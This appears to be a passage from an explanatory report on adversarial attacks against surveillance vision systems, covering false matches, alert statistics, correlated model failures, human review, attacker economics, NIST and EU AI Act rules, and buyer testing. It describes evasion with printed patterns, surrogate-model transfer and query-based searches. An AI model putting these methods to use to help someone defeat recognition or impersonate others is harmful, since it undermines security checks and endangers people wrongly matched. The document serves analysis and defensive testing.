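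A false match, by contrast, prompts someone to act. In February 2024, London's face recognition cameras wrongly matched a passer-by, Shaun Thompson, to a person on a watchlist. Officers held him for 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents, the South East Londoner reports. This was an ordinary error, but a successful impersonation attack could lead to the same treatment.

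A broken track splits one person's record into two. A rule might trigger an alert when someone stays at a gate for 60 seconds. If a man stays for 80 seconds but his track breaks after 40, the software records two people who stayed for 40 seconds each, and neither triggers the alert. If his track number passes to a bystander instead, the system can recognise him correctly but attach his name to the bystander.

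Settings that limit repeated alerts can worsen the effects of a model's errors. During the Olympic trial, the Paris transport operator RATP set a minimum of 30 seconds between alerts of the same kind from the same camera zone. A false alert could therefore suppress a real one that followed within 30 seconds.

### Stored footage and evidence

The camera usually keeps recording even when the model misses a person, so someone can find that person in the footage later if they have a reason to look. If a man steals something from a yard, the owner will probably check that night's footage, but if he is wanted by the police and merely walks past, nobody has a reason to check it.

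Investigators may also search recordings by description instead of watching them. In *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, Schneier quotes a report that American police have used one camera network at least hundreds of times to look for people, with searches such as "person on skateboard". If a search relies on labels that the software attached during recording, it will not find anyone the software missed.

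Another model may still detect the man in the original footage. The attacker had to choose the pattern before walking past the camera, while the investigator can use a model that did not exist at the time. Perturbations often transfer between models, so another model may also miss him, but the investigator can try as many models as they like.

The chance to find a missed face by rechecking the data ends when the operator deletes it. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, immediately deletes the biometric data of people who trigger no alert, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Deletion protects the privacy of nearly everyone who passes, but it prevents anyone from rechecking that data.

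In court, a fooled detector matters little if the evidence is the footage itself, because people can see anyone the detector missed. SNCF's trial of automated video analysis led to one official offence report, about a person who had entered a closed tunnel. The report named the operator who saw the offence on live video and did not mention the algorithm that had alerted him. The risk is greater when the evidence is something software derived from the footage, such as a name, a plate number or a list of someone's movements. If the software confuses two people's tracks, it could place one of them somewhere they never went, and only a comparison with the footage would reveal the mistake.

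### How few alerts an attack removes

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera in a day and the police are looking for 10 of them. The system recognises 90% of the people it should (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. With N passers-by, W of them wanted, recall r and false alert rate f, the expected number of alerts is

$$A=rW+f(N-W).$$

This gives 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day. If an attack cuts recall to 20%, true alerts fall to 2 but false ones stay at about 100, so the total falls only from about 109 to 102. An operator is unlikely to notice this, because the daily total would typically vary by about 10 through chance alone.

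The number of confirmed matches is a better warning sign, since it falls from 9 to 2. If the daily count normally varied at random around 9, it would be two or fewer on only about 0.6% of days. However, an attack on this scale requires most of the wanted people to take part. If only one of them evades the system, confirmed matches fall from 9 to about 8, which is within normal daily variation.

The false alert rate in this example is far higher than the rate police report for face recognition. The Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. At that rate, the system in the example would produce 9 true alerts and usually no false ones. A drop from 9 alerts to 2 would then be easy to notice, provided the operator knew how many to expect.

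Operators cannot tell how many wanted people walked past, so they rarely know how many the system missed. In a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations, with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition.

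The station cameras may have missed wanted people, or there may have been none to find. The two forces also used their cameras in different places and perhaps with very different watchlists. The alert counts alone cannot show which explanation is right. To measure recall, the police would have to send volunteers whose faces are on a test watchlist past the same cameras and count how many the system recognises.

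### Ordinary errors in deployed systems

Deployed systems make many mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. The figures below cover only these errors, not how often attacks occur or succeed.

The Olympic trial is unusually well documented. The table shows what two transport operators recorded during the Games. The last column counts only the alerts that the operators considered relevant to their work, because an alert could be correct but useless, for example when it concerned a maintenance worker on the tracks.

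| Operator and event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Relevant alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, person in a closed area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| RATP, crowd too dense | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| RATP, abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| SNCF, abandoned object | 102 | 168 | 21 |

Station furniture triggered 94 of SNCF's 168 false alerts, and reflections, puddles and light triggered 35. Cleaning equipment accounted for 81 of the 102 correct alerts. The software also sometimes classified people, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects when they were sitting or standing still.

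Cannes, which used another company's software, had much worse results at its film festival. The system raised 37,194 alarms, and none required anyone to intervene on the ground. Its firearm detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, but missed some of the guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. It worked better at the Christmas market, after the city chose lower cameras and adjusted the settings. Only one alert there led officers to check in person, and it was for a blunt toy katana from a fairground stall.

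Misses are much less well documented than false alerts. To count them, people have to watch all the video and compare what they see with the alerts, and the operators rarely did so. The Comité d'évaluation had wanted staff to stage events, such as an abandoned bag or an intrusion, and check whether the software reacted. On one visit, it saw that the software had detected two police patrols in a restricted area and asked whether there had been others. The police checked and found none, which is encouraging, but the test covered only two events.

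Some operators also reduced false alerts by choosing less sensitive settings. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Games. An operator who does this cannot tell from the lack of alerts whether the system works. The French Senate found the trial's results too limited and incomplete to justify either keeping the technology or abandoning it.

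A number-plate reader's error rate depends on what it counts. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, cites a Californian police department's 2024 analysis of alerts from Flock Safety, whose technology more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use. Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, apparently describing the same analysis, reports that cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, which turns a figure about alerts into one about all plate reads.

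Even an accurate plate reader can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100,000 cars pass, 5 of them stolen, and the reader gets 99% of plates right. It misreads 1,000 plates, and suppose 12 of those misreadings happen to match entries on the list of stolen cars. If the reader also recognises all 5 stolen cars, 12 of the 17 alerts (71%) are false.

A plate reader can also cause a false match without misreading anything. Police arrested a journalist quoted by Schneier while he was driving a borrowed Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM. The plates reported stolen were 34 03 DTM, but police had left out the two small digits and entered only 34 DTM. Flock's software matched every plate with those characters because police often have only part of a number to search for. An officer told the journalist that the system was tracking four other cars in Minnesota for the same reason that week, so one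 incomplete entry in a shared database had affected at least five cars.

The false alert rate for live face recognition in London fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the South East Londoner. These figures are apparently shares of alerts, whereas the Metropolitan Police's figure of 0.0003% is a share of all faces scanned. Neither measure includes wanted people whom the system failed to recognise.

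### Two models that fail together

An obvious precaution is to run two different models on the same video. If an attack fools each of them 70% of the time and their failures are independent, it fools both 49% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same scenes, it fools both 70% of the time, and the second model adds nothing. In general,

$$P(\text{both fooled})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p),$$

where p is the rate for each model and ρ the correlation between their failures. With p at 0.7 and a correlation of 0.5, the attack fools both models about 60% of the time.

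The benefit also depends on how the system combines the two models' answers. The table continues the example of 100,000 passers-by, with a false alert rate of 0.1% for each model.

| Rule for raising an alert | Wanted people missed, independent failures | Wanted people missed, identical failures | False alerts, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model only | 70% | 70% | 100 |
| Either model finds a match | 49% | 70% | 200 |
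| Both models find a match | 91% | 70% | 0.1 |

When a system uses two recognition models, accepting a match from either one makes evasion harder but doubles the number of false alerts. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates false alerts, but someone who wants to avoid recognition then has to fool only one model. Requiring agreement makes more sense against impersonation, where the attacker has to make both models output the same wrong name.

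It is optimistic to assume that models fail independently, because separately trained models often share weaknesses. This is even more likely if two vendors start from the same open model. Lu and colleagues' attack on action detectors, computed using only a public video network, severely degraded all four systems built on that network. A customer who had bought two of these systems for safety would have gained almost no extra protection against the attack.

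It is unclear how far this applies to commercial surveillance products. Bill Swearingen, who demonstrated a patterned car at a security conference in 2026, told backers that his patterns defeated 11 open-source surveillance algorithms. Jalopnik concludes that they can also fool Flock's cameras, police body cameras and devices running Clearview AI's face recognition software. That would follow only if those products used the same models or had the same weaknesses, and the article gives no evidence of either.

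The Olympic trial provides a little evidence about ordinary errors. The fire detectors from its two vendors, Wintics and Videtics, both mistook car headlights, flashing beacons and illuminated signs for fire. They may have used the same model or similar training data, or bright lights in the street might confuse any fire detector. Either way, running both would not have removed these false alerts.

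A customer can measure the overlap in two products' failures, without knowing what is inside either, by running the same attacked footage through both and counting the scenes in which both fail. The attack should target both products at once, as Xu and colleagues' combined attack did, because an attack computed on only one can make the pair look safer than it is.

### Sensors that do not use images

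A switch on the gate is a more independent safeguard than a second camera model, because a printed pattern has no effect on it. If the attack fools the camera system 70% of the time and the switch fails 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail 7% of the time. The switch cannot show who opened the gate, and it does not detect someone who climbs the fence.

The Paris police found video analysis useful alongside intrusion detectors because it let them see an intruder before deciding whether to send anyone. At one Olympic site, they also sent drones to check alerts, which helped them dismiss false alarms quickly. Drones sent only after an alert cannot help when the system misses an intruder.

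Other sensors still depend on people using them correctly and not bypassing them. In April 2024, a student at a school in Dallas walked through metal detectors and later that day shot a classmate. School police blamed human error, Education Week (2026) reports. A year later, another student shot four people at the same school after a classmate let him in through a locked side door. Neither failure involved image recognition, so a more robust camera model would not have fixed either one.

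### What human reviewers can correct

A human reviewer is well placed to reject a false match, because a perturbation that misleads a network usually has little effect on a person comparing two pictures. Review therefore protects better against impersonation than against evasion. The value of review depends on whether the reviewer has time to compare the pictures and whether the decision reaches everyone who might act on the alert.

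A false alarm at Kenwood High School in Maryland shows how the second condition can fail. On 20 October 2025, the school's gun-detection software, made by Omnilert, flagged a student, Taki Allen, who had been eating crisps outside. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports a claim in the students' lawsuit that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's own staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the school district's safety staff had looked at the images and cancelled the alert.

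The cancellation did not stop the response. At 7:17 the principal, who had seen the original alert but not the cancellation, contacted a police officer assigned to the school. Police arrived at 7:23 with guns drawn and, according to the lawsuit, handcuffed Allen and three other teenagers. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert. One set of reviewers had forwarded the false alarm, and any recipient could still act on it after another set correctly rejected it.

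In the same system, Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district required a call to the police. If both rates apply to the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools, and fewer than 4 justified calling the police. The rest were not all software errors, since some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

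When almost every alert is unimportant, reviewers may stop taking them seriously. The Comité d'évaluation found that too many false alerts reduced operators' trust, and some staff in Paris and Cannes became discouraged during the first tests. At the Cannes festival, operators processed only 25,639 of the 37,194 alarms. If they had picked alarms at random, a real one would have had a 31% chance of going unprocessed. An attacker could therefore weaken a system by causing false alerts as well as by preventing true ones.

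The opposite danger is that reviewers trust the software too much, as the officers who stopped Thompson may have done. SNCF preferred that the software not mark the suspicious object, so that the marking would not influence how staff judged the picture. RATP would have liked the marking, which can make a mistake quicker to spot. The trial did not compare the two approaches.

These cases show how review can fail, but not how often. Measuring the failure rate would require an experiment in which reviewers judge a realistic mix of alerts that the researchers already know to be true or false. Some of the false alerts should come from adversarial images, since these may look different from the mistakes reviewers usually see.

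Such experiments would not measure cases that never reach a reviewer. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. According to Matthews, an injured student's lawsuit alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shots. No court has established this, but if it is true, the reviewers had no alert to assess.

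## How likely attacks are and what the rules require

People who want to avoid recognition rarely need adversarial perturbations, because they can wear a hood, cover their face or take a street without a camera. Some researchers therefore doubt that these perturbations matter much outside the laboratory. Their practical importance affects how much protection is worth paying for and, in the European Union, may affect what the law will require.

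### Easier ways past a camera

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) set out the sceptics' case in detail in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped to start the field with the one-step gradient attack. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the change invisible to people, but found no compelling example. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), it was still unclear how these rules applied to deployed vision systems.

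One published example is a site where cameras compare every face with a list of banned people, while guards check that visitors' faces are visible. A banned person can use any disguise that still looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. It doesn't have to resemble their own face, so a limit on how much each pixel can change does not describe the attacker's options. If no guards are present, even a crude mask will do. Someone who wants to pass as an authorised visitor would prefer a good prosthetic mask to printed glasses, because the mask fools the guard as well as the camera.

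The usual rules assume too weak an attacker in one respect. Robust accuracy is an average over randomly chosen images, but a banned group can choose which member to send. Suppose a system withstands an attack for 90% of people, with each person's result independent of the others. If a banned group has ten members and can find out in advance which of them the system misses, the chance that at least one can get in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

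Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial perturbations a low priority. They reasoned that an attacker will choose the working method that takes the least money and effort. They reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences and found that only three gave a financial cost and none counted human effort.

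They also point out that an attacker has to get past a whole system, not just one model. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) makes the same argument about systems in general. The argument is weaker for video surveillance, where fooling the detector alone can be enough to evade detection. Impersonation is harder because the false identity has to pass every later check, including human review.

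### Copying and selling a pattern

An attacker with a good surrogate model doesn't need access to the deployed model's gradients, because attacks built on the surrogate can transfer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, raises one of the sceptics' objections, that a real attacker has no such access. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describe researchers who got past a commercial email filter using what they had learned from a surrogate they trained themselves.

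Attackers can also search for a perturbation without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, reports that the patterns on Bill Swearingen's car came from 31 million rounds of testing and adjustment. Apruzzese and colleagues could therefore be right about gradients even if computed patterns became common.

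How well such methods work on commercial products is less certain. Earlier studies had reported success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks directly on cloud image services, found them less effective than that, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier tests.

The second reply to the sceptics is that one person can design a pattern and many can use it. An attacker's expected gain is roughly

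$$G=pB-\frac{F}{n}-c,$$

where p is the chance of success, B the value of succeeding, F the cost of designing the method, n the number of people who share that cost, and c what each person spends on materials.

Suppose avoiding recognition is worth €1,000 to a thief. A mask that costs €5 and works 95% of the time gives an expected gain of €945. A printed pattern costs €50,000 to design and €100 to produce, and works 60% of the time. A thief who designs it alone loses €49,500 on average, but if 1,000 people share the design cost, each gains €450. The mask is still the better choice unless it would attract attention, for example because guards stop anyone who wears one.

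Companies already sell clothing that they say confuses face recognition. Schneier (2026) worries in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that it is "mostly security theater", because nobody has tested it seriously and a software update could make it useless. Camera manufacturers can also buy any pattern that is on sale and train their models on it. According to Cluley, Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline for this reason.

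### Incidents and demonstrations

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector had classified with low confidence. Some contained images altered to evade the detector, but the attackers had used simple tricks instead of optimisation.

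The table separates real attacks from demonstrations. All the cases except the car come from Vassilev and colleagues.

| Case | Method | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ID.me face checks for US unemployment benefits, 2020 | Masks, deepfakes, pictures of other people | Incident |
| Alleged $2.5 million benefit fraud through ID.me, 2022 | Wigs | Incident |
| Phishing pages | Cropping, masking, blurring | Incident |
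| Proofpoint email filter | Attack developed with a surrogate model | Demonstration |
| Car driven past a number-plate camera, 2026 | Computed pattern | Demonstration |

ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in six months, so many people will try to deceive face recognition for money, but the known methods were simple. Deepfakes do require a neural network, but they show a different face instead of perturbing the original. None of the three incidents involved a surveillance camera, and someone applying for benefits online has more control over what the camera sees than a passer-by does.

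Lists of "real-world" attacks often mix attacks by researchers with malicious ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. In some of them, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to do so. Vassilev and colleagues mix the two when they write in their introduction that perturbations have caused self-driving cars to swerve into oncoming lanes and people wearing glasses to be misidentified in high-security settings. The glasses came from a research project, and Vassilev and colleagues list no such event in their section on real-world evasion.

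The lack of recorded incidents is only weak evidence that nobody has evaded a camera this way, since a successful evasion produces no alert. It is better evidence against impersonation, which leads to a false match that someone may investigate.

Similarly, the phishing study covered only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. The study's size is also unclear. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues report about 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022, but Vassilev and colleagues report 4,600, of which 100 were adversarial. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

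On this evidence, operators should expect masks, hoods and wigs far more often than computed patterns. The demonstrations show that this could change, but they can't be used to estimate when.

### A security flaw or a way to opt out

Vassilev and colleagues classify evasion as an "integrity violation", meaning an attack that makes a system give wrong results. Police and other operators have good reason to see it that way, because a pattern that hides a peaceful protester from a camera works just as well for someone wanted for a violent crime.

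Swearingen began his project because he wanted to attend a protest but felt uncomfortable about being tracked. He calls privacy a fundamental right and describes the patterns as a way to "opt out of being tracked". Passers-by usually cannot refuse a scan, and false matches harm innocent people, such as Shaun Thompson in London. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* likewise treats attacks as potentially useful to society.

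The software logged nothing, but Swearingen's car was still visible on the recording. He leaves the number plate uncovered because hiding it is illegal. Cluley thinks it is an open question whether covering the bodywork with such a pattern could also become an offence. A driver who uses one is therefore trying to avoid automatic logging, which is a more limited aim than hiding from the police altogether.

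Even people who object to the tracking may doubt that patterns are the right answer. Patterns protect only the people who use them, and someone who trusts a pattern that doesn't work may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Schneier quotes a commentator named Bell, who accepts that the products are untested but values the clothing as "a visible sign of resistance", which it can be whether or not the pattern fools a camera.

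More robust models would help police find suspects but also make it harder for protesters to avoid tracking, so robustness would not settle the disagreement. Limits on where cameras may operate and how long operators may keep the data would protect everyone who passes the cameras, but only if operators obey them.

### What the US guidance covers

The NIST catalogue (AI 100-2) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For evasion, it covers white-box, black-box and transfer attacks. It lists adversarial training, certified methods such as randomized smoothing, and formal verification as the most promising defences, all with limitations.

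Vassilev and colleagues write that defences need to be tested against "strong adaptive attacks", and that developers should try to break their own defences. They also warn that results from different papers often cannot be compared because the assumptions and methods differ.

NIST AI 100-2 contains no pass mark and no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable. NIST describes its guidance as "voluntary". If a supplier claims to follow AI 100-2, a buyer still has to ask which attacks the supplier ran and what the results were.

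### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include biometrics, according to ITCKO's *EU AI Omnibus*, and law enforcement and border control, according to SAIG. A detector that finds people at a company's gate without identifying them does not clearly belong to any of these groups.

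The rules for these uses do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The standards matter because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement, once the EU has published that standard in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

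CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, is the cybersecurity standard for Article 15(5) and the one most relevant to adversarial perturbations, but it is still a draft. Its scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, includes measures against "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake", but only "where appropriate".

Because of those two words, the dispute over how likely attacks are could have legal consequences. The draft has clauses on deciding which threats and risks are relevant, followed by clauses on adversarial testing, the attacker's assumed knowledge and acceptance criteria. A supplier might argue that it doesn't need to test against computed patterns because they are not a relevant risk for its product.

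The public consultation on the draft ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Work on a separate robustness standard began only on 4 August, according to the project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Until the high-risk rules apply, Article 15 does not oblige suppliers to prove that their surveillance systems resist adversarial perturbations. After that, what they must prove will depend largely on the unfinished standards.

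Public accuracy figures for face recognition do not fill this gap. The British figure of 89%, for example, includes no separate rate for people trying to evade recognition. Unless a test report lists adversarial inputs and gives separate results for them, it is safer to assume its figures describe ordinary conditions.

### What a buyer could ask for

Suppose the owner of the gated yard wants to buy a new system. The contract could first define the threat as someone who wants to reach the gate without triggering an alert, who can buy a printed pattern and wear anything that wouldn't make a guard stop them, but who cannot edit the video or inspect the model. The tests should also include hoods, masks and umbrellas, which attackers are more likely to use than printed patterns.

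The contract should then specify how strong an attack the system must withstand. For a printed pattern, it should state the largest area the pattern may cover and the range of distances, angles and lighting in which the system has to work. If an attacker might be able to alter the video stream, the contract should also state the largest change to each pixel value that the system must withstand.

The tester should compute the perturbations on surrogate models that the supplier has not seen, including some adversarially trained ones. If the supplier built its product on a public model, the tester should also include that model, because attackers can download it too.

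A supplier should also give an independent tester full access to design an adaptive attack. If the supplier refuses, black-box results are still useful. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge have value because such attackers are more common. But the supplier shouldn't present those results as evidence of protection against an attacker who knows the system.

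The tests must use the version of the model that the buyer will run. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and computation on small devices. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can add weaknesses the original model did not have.

The final tests should use the buyer's own cameras and normal video compression, and count the alerts that reach the operator. Each volunteer should walk the same route in plain clothes, in a random pattern and in the adversarial pattern. If the system misses 5% of people in plain clothes, 8% in the random pattern and 30% in the adversarial one, about 22 percentage points of that 30% are due to the adversarial design.

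The number of walks matters as well. If the system misses nobody in n independent walks, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is 14% after 20 walks and 1% after 300. Repeated walks by one person on one afternoon are not independent, so the tests need different people, days and weather.

An update that makes an old pattern useless may make the system vulnerable to a pattern it used to resist. The supplier should therefore repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.
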